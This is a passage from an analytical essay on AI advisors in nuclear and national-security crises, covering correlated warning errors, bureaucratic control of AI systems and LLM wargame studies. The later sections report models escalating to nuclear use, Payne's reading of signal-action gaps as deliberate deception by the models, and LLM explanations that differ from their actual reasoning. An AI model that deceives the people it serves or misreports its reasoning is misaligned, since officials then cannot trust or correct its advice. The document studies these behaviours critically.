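Filtering matters most in missile warning, where dual phenomenology is supposed to catch false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack in a given watch period is 1 in 100,000. Each of two warning channels detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 periods without an attack.

Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack once an alarm has sounded. It divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm, true or false. For one alarm:

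P(attack | one alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

So a single alarm from a channel that catches 99 per cent of attacks means there is about a 1 per cent chance that an attack is under way. In 100 million such periods there would be 1,000 attacks, and the channel would detect 990 of them, but it would also give about 100,000 false alarms.

Now suppose both channels sound and their errors are independent. The probabilities multiply:

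P(attack | two alarms) = (0.99² × 0.00001) / (0.99² × 0.00001 + 0.001² × 0.99999) ≈ 0.907

When both channels report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 91 per cent. In the same 100 million periods, both channels would detect about 980 attacks, and both would give a false alarm in only about 100 periods. Dual phenomenology works almost entirely because such double errors are rare.

If a single AI model interprets the data from both channels and makes the same errors on both, the second alarm sounds whenever the first does. The probability of both alarms sounding is then 0.99 during an attack and 0.001 otherwise, the same as for one alarm, so the chance of an attack given two alarms is still about 1 per cent. The officers on duty would see two channels in agreement and might reasonably believe that they had confirmation.

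Errors can do damage even when they only partly coincide. The table shows the result for different degrees of overlap. Every row except the last assumes that the channels miss attacks independently.

| Share of one channel's false alarms that the other repeats | False double alarms in 100 million periods | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | about 100 | 91% |
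| 1 in 100 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| All | about 100,000 | 1% |

If the second channel repeats just one false alarm in a hundred, a confirmed alarm is little more reliable than a coin toss. Assaad and Williams give general reasons to expect some shared errors. The parts of an AI system depend on one another, so an error in one can cause errors in others, and several systems may use the same sensors and data streams. Channels can share sensor errors without AI too. But in June 1980 officers recognised the false alarm partly because different command posts were seeing different attacks. A model that merged all the data into one consistent picture might have removed that clue.

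The arithmetic does not rule out using AI to combine the channels. A model that examines both sets of data together might detect that a flash on the satellite image has no matching radar track, and so give far fewer false alarms than either channel alone. If it gave one false alarm in a million periods, an alarm from the model would also imply a 91 per cent chance of attack. But that rate would be hard to prove. Engineers would need about three million test periods without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million, and the tests would have to resemble a real crisis.

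The starting probability matters as much as the error rates. If leaders believe that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100, because relations have collapsed and enemy forces are moving, one alarm raises their estimate to 91 per cent. Leaders base their starting estimate on intelligence summaries, so an AI advisor that overstated the danger in the morning briefing could make a false alarm in the afternoon far more convincing, even if a separate system produced the alarm.

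Benjamin Zala, another participant in the Australian project, would limit what governments do with AI-assisted warnings. In his brief for Erskine, he gives calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack as a suitable use of AI. The limit makes sense because a 1 per cent chance of attack may justify moving a vulnerable aircraft but could hardly justify firing a missile that nobody can recall. Evasive moves still carry risk, because an adversary may see them and mistake them for preparations to attack.

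The calculation follows from its assumptions, but how often a shared model's errors coincide across channels has to be measured. Engineers could feed recorded false events and simulated faults into each channel, first with separate models and then with a shared one, and count how often both channels raise an alarm at the same time.

### Longer menus, and who writes them

Some researchers hope that AI will give leaders more options. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that AI is valuable for mapping the many ways a crisis could develop, and that people are wrong to judge it by whether it can predict how a war will end. Keay gives an LLM doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the same crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions. A staff that now examines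 a handful of scenarios might one day examine millions, and would see which of its assumptions the outcome depends on.

Senior officers seem interested in AI advisors. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher quoted by Futurism, has heard combatant commanders ask for someone who can apply all the results of a war game in a crisis.

However, hundreds of runs of one model are not independent of each other. If the model has learned a mistaken view of how Chinese leaders think, every run will share it, and the spread of outcomes will reflect the model's assumptions rather than the range of real possibilities. Keay is reassured that tabletop exercises with people led him to similar conclusions, but he had also given the model lessons from wargames, so some of this agreement may come from those lessons.

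A leader can't read a million scenarios, so a person or program must reduce them to three or four, and that choice matters more than how many there were originally. Unlike Keay, Vold wants AI to help commanders consider fewer options. US Army guidance already allows commanders who are very short of time to have their staff develop only one course of action, which they often pick by intuition. Vold thinks a ranked list of options could inform that intuition, while the commander would still decide.

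Vold's argument depends on commanders already having good intuition. She cites Sjøgren's interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers, who relied on judgement, discretion and intuition when planning. But she also says that intuition is specific to a field and develops through practice where people can fail safely. No living commander has practised nuclear war against a real enemy. Her argument is therefore stronger for moving a brigade than for advising a president on a nuclear strike, and she stops short of recommending that governments adopt such systems.

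A ranked list may anchor its readers, who tend to judge later ideas by the first ones they saw. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers began with an air strike and took most of a week to move away from it. An AI advisor that produced a polished list in the first ten minutes could set the terms of the discussion before anyone had asked what the government wanted to achieve. In Kennedy's case, it could also have loosened the focus on an air strike by proposing a blockade on the first morning. Anchoring would give the first list great influence, but whether that helps or harms depends on the options it contains.

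Slovic and Lin describe a survey experiment that shows how much the options offered can affect a decision. Nearly 3,000 American adults read about an imaginary ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could choose to continue the war or to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a major city, which would prevent further American troop deaths. The strike was supported by 31.6 per cent of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and still by 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill 2 million.

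The participants then saw both strikes side by side and reconsidered. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison made them notice the difference. But total support for using either nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, mostly for the smaller strike. Slovic and Lin conclude that the worse option had made 100,000 deaths look acceptable. They also infer that more accurate information from AI would not, on its own, lead people to give those deaths proper weight.

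The experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were members of the public answering a survey, without the pressures or advice a president faces. They also answered twice, so some may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked them to reconsider. Even so, the result casts serious doubt on the idea that more options are always better. A system that lists every feasible strike will include some terrible ones, which could make the others seem moderate. Researchers could test this in wargames with serving officials by randomly adding an extreme strike to some of the AI-generated menus and comparing the players' choices.

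A menu of options can also mislead by what it omits. Vold suggests that an AI system could present its ranking in a decision matrix, a table that scores each option on several criteria and that staffs already fill in by hand. Expected losses, flying time and the share of targets destroyed are easy to score, but an ally's trust or an adversary's humiliation is not. If the system leaves out whatever it can't score, waiting will tend to rank low, because its main benefit, that the situation may improve, is hard to score. An LLM can at least discuss humiliation, so this criticism applies more to systems that produce numerical rankings. A model trained on doctrine and military history will also rarely produce options that are rare in those sources.

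The most attractive proposal may be a standing opponent, an AI advisor whose only task is to argue against whatever plan the staff prefers. It has no career to protect, and nobody can dismiss it as a known hard-liner, as McCone's colleagues dismissed him. But an opponent that objects to everything soon becomes easy to ignore. If the same model wrote the plan, it may overlook the same flaws when criticising it. In the hypothetical system that Assaad and Williams describe, a single error in the shared threat analysis could likewise make both the danger and the remedy look convincing.

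A staff college could test whether a standing opponent is useful by giving it some sound plans and some with a serious hidden defect. To pass, the opponent would have to object noticeably more strongly to the defective plans, and officers would have to change those plans more often than the sound ones. Running the trial once with an opponent built on the planner's own model, and again with one built on a different model and different data, would also measure how much the opponent's independence matters.

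## Arguments about AI, agency power and institutional learning

An AI advisor's independence depends partly on which agency controls it, and the bureaucratic politics model predicts that officials will bargain over that control.

Such bargaining may not matter much in a crisis. Andrew Imbrie, a former State Department official, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (War on the Rocks, 2019) that it matters less when events move fast and on questions of force, because agencies then tend to defer to the president. He thought it matters more when governments divide scarce money, when career officials make the decisions, and when agencies draw up options or carry out a choice. He added that most leaders know little about AI, which leaves much of its design to experts inside the agencies. If he is right, in peacetime, when their influence is greatest, agencies will decide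 what an AI advisor contains, and the president will rely on the result in a crisis with little time to change it.

### A workshop on a blockade of Taiwan

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe a workshop they ran for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Experts on technology and on the region worked through a fictional Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences.

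Unexpectedly, AI might slow a decision down, although Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had said in November 2023 that it could speed up commanders' decisions. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system behind the assistant, because they would not trust its recommendations until they understood the reasons for them. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts at the table.

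AI used outside the room could also cause delay. The organisers considered a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to establish that it was fake, and by then the public might already be demanding a tougher response.

The workshop concluded that an AI assistant could either reduce or worsen groupthink, the tendency of a close group to settle on one view too early. It could argue against the group's preferred plan or raise an option nobody had mentioned. But people might hesitate to contradict it if they thought it knew everything, and one participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there.

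On misperception, the organisers supposed that American intelligence had found an AI system deep in China's decision-making, with no human in the loop. Beijing might advertise such a system to show that it was committed to escalating. The experts found Chinese moves very hard to interpret because they couldn't tell whether a person or a machine had chosen them. Chivvis and Kavanagh worry that officials would assume the system's designers intended an aggressive move, even if a malfunction had caused it. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing of Americans when the adversary's weapon used AI than when only a human operated it.

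The experts did show curiosity about the assistant, and a workshop like this can reveal questions that its organisers had not thought of, but it can't show how large an effect is or how often it would occur. Chivvis and Kavanagh do not report how many people took part, how they recorded the discussion, or whether any group faced the same crisis without the assistant. Nobody timed a decision, so the conclusion about delay is an inference from the questions people asked.

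The delay may also reflect the tool's novelty. People tend to question a new tool, especially one that exists only as a description. Officials who had trained with an assistant for a year would already have asked most of their questions, and Chivvis and Kavanagh themselves think prior experience could determine whether AI helps or harms. A blockade also leaves time for questions, unlike a missile warning. In a ten-minute conference, officials who did not already trust the system would probably have to ignore its advice or accept it without examining it.

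### How ownership could turn into influence

The workshop's remaining conclusion was that an AI advisor would strengthen agencies that are already strong, because those with the largest budgets are the most likely to build the most capable systems. In Washington, this favours the Department of Defense over the State Department. The agency that owns a system also chooses its data and algorithms, and its developers build in their own assumptions, often without meaning to.

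In the Taiwan case, a Pentagon system might hold detailed records of ships, missiles and ports. It might score each option by how much cargo would reach the island and how many ships the US Navy would lose. An embassy's report on how Japan would react might never enter the system, or might enter it as text that doesn't affect the scores.

The agency that owns the system would then carry its advantage into the meeting. The defence secretary's staff would know how to question the system and what its scores leave out, while the secretary of state might be seeing the output for the first time. A State Department objection could sound like mere opinion next to the system's calculations. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect the Pentagon to have more influence on the decision as a result.

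Giving the defence department more influence would not necessarily increase support for using force. Schub found that an adviser's department predicted the information he gave far better than the policy he favoured. A Pentagon system might therefore mainly displace political information about the adversary, and the president could then choose a cautious option for poor reasons as easily as an aggressive one.

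The argument that the department with the most money will have the best system looks weaker than it did in 2024. Erskine and Miller list agreements from late that year under which Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for American defence and intelligence work through partner companies. A small department can buy much the same model as a large one, but it can't buy another department's files or quickly train people to use the system on them. Control of data and expertise therefore probably matters more to the ownership argument than the budget for building a model.

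Buying a model also gives its supplier some influence. In a brief for Erskine, the political scientist Sarah Logan points out that intelligence agencies cannot easily check the data behind a vendor's model for errors or outside interference. A dispute with a supplier can disrupt an agency's tools. The US Air Force, for example, told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software. It suspended the instruction within a month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

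A president could try to prevent any one department from controlling the AI advisor. CSIS's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* proposes bringing AI into the president's own coordinating staff, which still shapes policy debates with Word documents and PowerPoint slides. That would reduce the Pentagon's advantage but give one to the national security adviser, who runs this staff. The staff would still depend on the departments for data. Chinese leaders have long complained of "information islands", according to War on the Rocks, but have had little success in making their ministries share data.

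Nobody has observed an AI advisor shifting power between departments in this way. The claim about the meeting is the easiest to check. Organisers of a staff exercise could give every group the same machine assessment and randomly vary which department presents it as its own. If the presenting department's views gained no extra weight, ownership would matter only through the content of the advice.

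### Several machines, several answers

Erskine and Miller doubt that a leader would receive advice from only one AI system. The US intelligence community has 18 organisations and an annual budget of more than $100 billion, and a Washington insider they quote lists several agencies that refuse to work with one another. Erskine and Miller therefore expect different organisations, and even different groups within one organisation, to adopt their own AI systems for their own purposes. A president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons might face several competing assessments, each from a separate "loop" of people and machines. Officials might merge the assessments beforehand, but the merged version could end up containing only the points that every system supports.

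Rivalry of this kind would weaken the owner of any single system. It might also prevent mistakes, depending on how independent the systems are and what the leader does when they disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three systems judge whether a strike is justified. Each supports 10 per cent of unjustified strikes and opposes 10 per cent of justified ones, and their errors are independent.

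| Support needed before the leader acts | Chance of backing an unjustified strike | Chance of blocking a justified one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one system | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| At least two systems | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three systems | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Following the majority of the three systems is much safer than relying on any one of them. If the leader waits for all three to agree, unjustified strikes become very rare, but the government fails to act in more than a quarter of the cases that call for action. Many people would gladly accept this risk of paralysis when the decision is whether to launch a nuclear strike, but they might not when it is whether to move aircraft out of danger.

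The first row describes a leader who looks for a convenient answer. A president who already wants to strike can ask one agency after another until one of their AI systems supports a strike, and each additional system makes this more likely. With 18 independent systems of this quality, at least one would support an unjustified strike 85 per cent of the time. That support might also be more useful to the president than an official's, because it looks impartial. Agreeing on the rule before the crisis would help, though only the president's own restraint could enforce it.

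All this depends on errors being independent, as with the two warning channels. If the agencies bought the same model and fed it the same reports, every figure in the table could be 10 per cent.

Disagreement between AI systems can be useful even without a voting rule, because it shows that the evidence supports more than one reading. In a slow crisis, staff can find out whether two systems differ because one has a newer photograph or because one assumes that the adversary is bluffing. With only ten minutes, they can do little more than report the disagreement. A merged assessment would hide it, which is another case of uncertainty absorption. The summary for the president would therefore need to state which system disagreed and why.

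### The people who fit the system in

*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses the term "integrators" for the people who decide how the company that builds a model connects with the minister who reads its output. They tell developers what users need, connect the system to existing software and procedures, train users, and maintain the system afterwards. People rarely notice them unless something goes wrong. They include project managers, interface designers, security specialists and lawyers, and they usually have both technical knowledge and military experience.

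Müller and colleagues illustrate the importance of integrators with failures in how people used technology. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan of attack. In 2025, senior American officials discussed an imminent operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal and accidentally included a journalist, because one official's phone had saved the wrong number after an automatic suggestion. Nobody broke the app's encryption. Trained integrators would probably have objected to using a public app on an ordinary phone, but the officials had not asked any, so the case also shows that integrators can help only when officials consult them.

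Integrators work between developers and users, in what Müller and colleagues call a "sandwich position". Developers often know little about war or international law, and users often know little about statistics. Users are also far more powerful than integrators. A general or minister can overrule an integrator or dismiss an outside consultant, so an integrator may keep quiet about a fault. Ordinary testing is also difficult, because a system for heads of government has only a handful of users, who change with elections.

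Powerful users tend to want simple tools. Müller and colleagues cite a US military planning aid from 2003 that gave officers a rich, flexible way to describe their intentions, but the officers kept asking for one simple way to enter them. An integrator who grants such a request may remove the caveats that made the advice reliable, but the user may go back to a free chatbot if the integrator refuses.

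Müller and colleagues work through this problem for a government that wants to use a commercial LLM in decisions about war. They pose ten groups of questions, or "pillars", starting with whether anyone should use such a model for this purpose at all. Later pillars cover its training data, the limits of adjusting a finished model, and what users need to know about its faults. Whoever integrates the model would then log its inputs and outputs, compare its advice with established legal and military doctrine, and require several people to independently verify any attack based on that advice. There would also be one central way to switch the model off.

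In terms of the bureaucratic politics model, integrators help build the action channels. They influence which databases the system can read, whether the first screen shows one recommendation or three, and who may ask a follow-up question. Müller and colleagues note that integrators have some bargaining power because nobody can install the system properly without them, but leave open whether integrators should use that power to influence decisions about war. If a single department employs all the integrators, the ownership argument applies to these design choices too.

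The case for integrators relies on reasoning and selected examples. The ten pillars come from work on ethics in mathematics, and the researchers have used them in industry and teaching, but no government has shown that they improve a decision about war. This would be hard to show. Müller and colleagues point out that when advice to go to war is wrong, nobody can know what would have happened otherwise, whereas when a code fails, the enemy reads the message and may act on it.

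### Whether a state can still learn from its decisions

Governments nevertheless try to learn from their wars. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis argue that AI advisors could make them worse at institutional learning, in which an organisation examines what it did and changes its own rules and structures, so that the lesson outlasts the people who drew it. They fear that this ability would gradually weaken as AI systems spread through a state's procedures. They call such systems "Borgs in the org", after the part-machine species in *Star Trek*.

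Erskine and Davis's main example of successful learning is the British inquiry into the Iraq War. Prime Minister Gordon Brown announced it in 2009, and Sir John Chilcot's committee published its report seven years later. The committee found that Britain had joined the 2003 invasion before exhausting peaceful alternatives and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. The government then reviewed how information and advice reached ministers and how officials could correct a failing strategy. Erskine and Davis use the case to show that a state can examine its decision against accepted principles, such as going to war only as a last resort, and then reform its own procedures. They do not claim that the reforms were perfect or will prevent another unjustified war.

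They identify four obstacles that AI advisors could put in the way:

- **Disrupted structures.** AI changes the route that information takes to a decision. Existing chains of command and lines of accountability may break, along with the reviews that depended on them. Erskine and Davis accept that this may be temporary.
- **Obscured decisions.** A later inquiry can read what a model recommended but may be unable to find out why. It then can't tell which part of the process to fix.
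- **Automation bias in the rules.** Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. An organisation can build it into its procedures, for example by cutting the time allowed for checks until staff regard them as pointless and drop them.
- **Stronger resistance to change.** A model trained on past data strengthens an organisation's existing preference for what it has done before.

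Erskine and Davis present these obstacles as challenges for future research to test. The third seems the most serious, because it requires no unusual technology and fits what is known about routines. A ministry that has shortened its checks to save time will have fewer chances to discover that the shorter checks miss errors. The fourth is less convincing, since officials also learn from the past, and a ministry can replace a model faster than a generation of staff.

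AI could also help a state learn. In another brief for Erskine, Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, argues that armed forces could use AI to spread lessons faster and connect what small units discover with decisions about strategy. He thinks success would depend almost entirely on people and their culture. Both accounts may be true of the same army, because learning to fight better is a different task from asking whether the war was justified.

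The most direct reply concerns the second obstacle. According to *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can record the information it considered and the options it rejected. Corridor conversations leave no such record, and ministers' memories change. If investigators had the original model and its inputs, they could also rerun it without one intelligence report to see whether the recommendation changed, which they cannot do with a prime minister.

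Erskine and Davis anticipate part of this reply. They accept that outputs are easy to document but think the record only appears to provide openness, because even a model's developers often cannot explain how it produced an answer. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't solve the problem, since Müller and colleagues note cases in which an LLM's explanation differed from the reasoning it had used. Rerunning the model would show what its answer depended on, which is often what an investigator most needs to know, but not whether the president had read the answer or been persuaded by it.

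The reply also assumes that somebody keeps the records, which US rules do not always require. In August 2026, the US National Archives and Records Administration issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which treats AI output as a likely federal record if an agency saves it and uses it for official business. Results that the agency never acts on are probably not records, and a log of employees' queries probably does not become one merely because the system has kept it. An agency could therefore lawfully discard options that its staff considered and rejected.

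Under the same guidance, commercial products such as ChatGPT and Gemini are not federal records unless an agency has significantly modified them. An agency may also destroy some intermediate records once it has produced the final document. Investigators might therefore have the finished briefing but not the prompts or model version used to write it. Agencies can keep more, and NARA counts reliance on material in a decision as a reason to treat it as a record. The National Archives of Australia's *Information management for records created using Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies* tells agencies to decide which outputs, prompts and sources to keep based on risk. That test would justify keeping almost all of them for a system that advises on war.

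Full records could still give a misleading picture of how a decision was made. Officials who know that a system logs every question may ask awkward questions elsewhere, as they already do when meetings are minuted. The log would then show a careful exchange with the system but omit the argument that led to the decision.

An inquiry may not need to understand the model completely. Erskine and Miller describe Logan's proposal to borrow from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which let a court assign responsibility without certainty about what happened or complete records of the decision. Judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on DNA tests and satellite images whose workings they could not follow themselves, as long as the parties could challenge the evidence and other sources supported it. An inquiry could treat an AI assessment the same way by asking what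 else officials knew at the time and whether anyone had been free to dispute the assessment.

That freedom would have to exist before the crisis. Yee-Kuang Heng, a security scholar in Tokyo, recommends in a brief for Erskine that governments set up a "challenge function", with staff who routinely question AI-assisted analysis in normal times. Their written objections would give a later inquiry evidence of what people doubted and how their superiors responded, which a log of the model's outputs cannot provide.

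## Experiments that put AI models in crisis decisions

Researchers have measured what LLMs choose when someone describes a crisis and asks them what to do, which is more basic than measuring an AI advisor's effect on ministries or inquiries. Most of these experiments cast the model as a head of government, so they test it more directly as a leader than as an advisor.

### Two wargames from 2024

A wargame is a structured simulation of a conflict in which players make decisions and see the consequences. In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame in which copies of the same AI model governed all eight invented countries. Each turn, the copies chose from a list of actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models this way, and all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict.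 In some cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose the most violent actions.

The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether officials would have been calmer. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with people. Teams drawn from 214 national-security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the researchers then gave language models the same choices. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The game had no nuclear options.

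In some runs, the model wrote out a discussion among team members before it chose. The researchers described these discussions as a "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the team members were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the result. The simulated officials barely disagreed, so these discussions may be a poor way to simulate bargaining in a cabinet.

### A tournament between three models

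*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), published in February 2026, describes the experiment that drew the most attention. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

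The two countries resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), while State Beta has more army divisions (140 to 16). President Alpha is a cautious intellectual who worries about looking weak, and Premier Beta is a cunning party boss with a high tolerance for risk.

Each turn had three steps:

- **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and how far it could trust the opponent.
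- **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
- **Decision.** It announced an intention, called the signal, and separately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's choice until the next turn. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored each option from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Each model received a record of its opponent's signals and actions over the last five turns, and serious deceptions stayed on the record longer.

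Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulator would raise it by one to three steps. The simulator told only the side that had the accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. Some accounts misreported this figure. *AI Models Escalate to Nuclear Use in 95% of War Simulations*, by Uncrowned Guard, presents it as the share of cases in which models went further than their own reasoning supported, but the simulator, not the models, raised those actions.

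Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of actions. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

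Payne interprets many of the gaps between signals and actions as deliberate deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but went beyond them 70 per cent of the time in the middle of the ladder. Part of this contrast may come from the scale. In his overall figures, Payne counted an action as a match if it fell within 50 points of the signal. The conventional steps are close together, so announcing a diplomatic protest (3 points) and then sending troops across the border (50 points) would have counted as a match. Most nuclear steps are 75 to 150 points apart, so a one-step difference counted as a mismatch. But the scale can't explain why nearly all of Claude's mismatches in the middle of the ladder were upwards.

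One of Payne's most dramatic examples also looks weaker on inspection. By his own record, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns in a game about the survival of the regime, then signalled an "expanded nuclear campaign" and chose exactly that on the same turn. An accident turned it into a full strategic nuclear attack, yet Payne writes that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for empty threats.

### What "95 per cent" counts

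News outlets reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gives the percentage, and The Daily Perspective's *AI Goes Nuclear* (2026) gives the count as 20 games out of 21. The headline of the university's own announcement, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear signalling rather than use, but the same page quotes Payne as saying that 95 per cent of games involved tactical nuclear use.

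The paper reports that in 95 per cent of games, both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. In a separate count, at least one side reached 450 points on the ladder, the step called "limited nuclear use", also in 95 per cent of games. The exception to the second count must be the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, since neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

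The second count is flawed because it includes every step from 450 points upwards, and two of those steps are threats that involve no detonation. At 850 points a state targets the enemy's major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a final strike. Payne mentions three occasions on which a state threatened strategic retaliation without the full consequences that the rules attached to such threats once someone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were three separate games with no later strike, the number of games with real nuclear use would fall from 20 to 17, which is still most of them.

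The table shows how often each model reached each level. Every model has 14 entries, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above (125+) | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Strategic threat or above (850+) | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Strategic nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 14% | 7% |

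GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war twice, both times through accidents. Gemini did so once, by choice.

The figure of 95 per cent also depends on counting games instead of choices. A game counts if either side crosses the line on any turn, and the average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices. If a model used a nuclear weapon in only 2 per cent of its choices, independently each time, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. Payne counts 28 choices of 450 points or more that were followed by another turn. Even if every choice on the last turn of every game had also been at that level, the total would be 70 out of 658, so between 4 and 11 per cent of all choices crossed the line. Counting games makes sense because a single crossing would be a catastrophe for a real government. But an official who asks a model for a single recommendation should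 expect something closer to the rate per choice.

### The deadline effect

Payne's most useful finding for crisis advice is that models played differently when games had deadlines. Nine of the games had only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve stopped after 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side held more territory at that point won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 points, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. Claude's wins fell from six out of six in open-ended games to two out of six with deadlines.

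GPT-5.2's written reasoning fits this pattern. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In open-ended games, it recognised that it was losing but still held back.

It is less certain that the deadline caused the change, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers, while the games with deadlines had much more alarming stories. In one, the model read that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it read about the nuclear taboo, and then that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. A model that escalated in these games may have been responding to the story rather than the deadline.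 Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the two, but thinks the deadline is the better explanation because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

The mineral contest is his best evidence, because its text does not mention nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 points or more in both of its games. Even there, the instructions combined the deadline with a winner-takes-all rule. The sample is also small, since GPT-5.2 played only twelve games and won six. If deadlines made no difference and those wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, it would still have lost all four open-ended games about 3 per cent of the time. It also faced Claude, the strongest player, in three of those four games, but in only three of the eight with deadlines.

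Running the mineral contest twenty times with the deadline and twenty times without it would give strong evidence on whether the deadline changes the model's behaviour. If it does, the result applies directly to nuclear warning, where no adviser can remove the ten-minute limit. Tests in slow crises would then be a poor guide to how a model behaves in fast ones.

Deadlines also exposed a weakness in forecasting. Before one of GPT-5.2's final attacks, Gemini's assessment included the possibility that its opponent's false alarms might hide preparations for a real strike, but its forecast was that the opponent would stop at a threat. A staff officer who read only the forecast would have missed the danger described in the assessment.

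### Did the rules reward escalation?

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, thinks the results may reflect the design of the game more than the tendencies of the models. According to Uncrowned Guard, he objected that the scoring seemed to reward whichever side had a slight advantage when nuclear war broke out. Geist also questioned a framework in which the outcome of a strategic nuclear exchange can count as a "win".

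Payne's rules largely support him. Each turn, the side that chose the higher step gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices. A lead of five points won the game outright. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not reward a settlement. A side that conceded while its opponent advanced would lose territory, so it is not very surprising that no model conceded anything.

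Another rule favoured crossing the nuclear threshold. The game scored threats against cities as much milder threats until someone used a nuclear weapon, and counted them in full after that. Payne included the rule to preserve the difference between threatening and acting, but it also meant that one small nuclear strike made every later threat against cities more valuable.

Payne's game rules out bargains that leave both sides better off, because one side's gain is always the other's loss. The Cuban missile crisis ended with a bargain of that kind. Kennedy's two promises let each leader tell himself that he had gained something and avoided a war.

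The rules rewarded escalation, but scoring can't be the whole explanation, because all three models played under the same rules and differed in how readily they escalated. GPT-5.2 lost open-ended games that it might have saved by escalating. The models also never saw the numbers behind the options, though they did see how territory had shifted after each turn and could have learned from that.

### Objectives or training data

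In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, the nuclear specialists Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation for why models escalate, based on the texts the models learned from. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Far fewer authors have written about how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is worse. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on being believed. They keep their doubts private, so those doubts probably never reach the training data.

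League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suggest that AI players escalate because of the game's objectives. They had AI players act for two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out some demonstrations of nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the two countries went to nuclear war.

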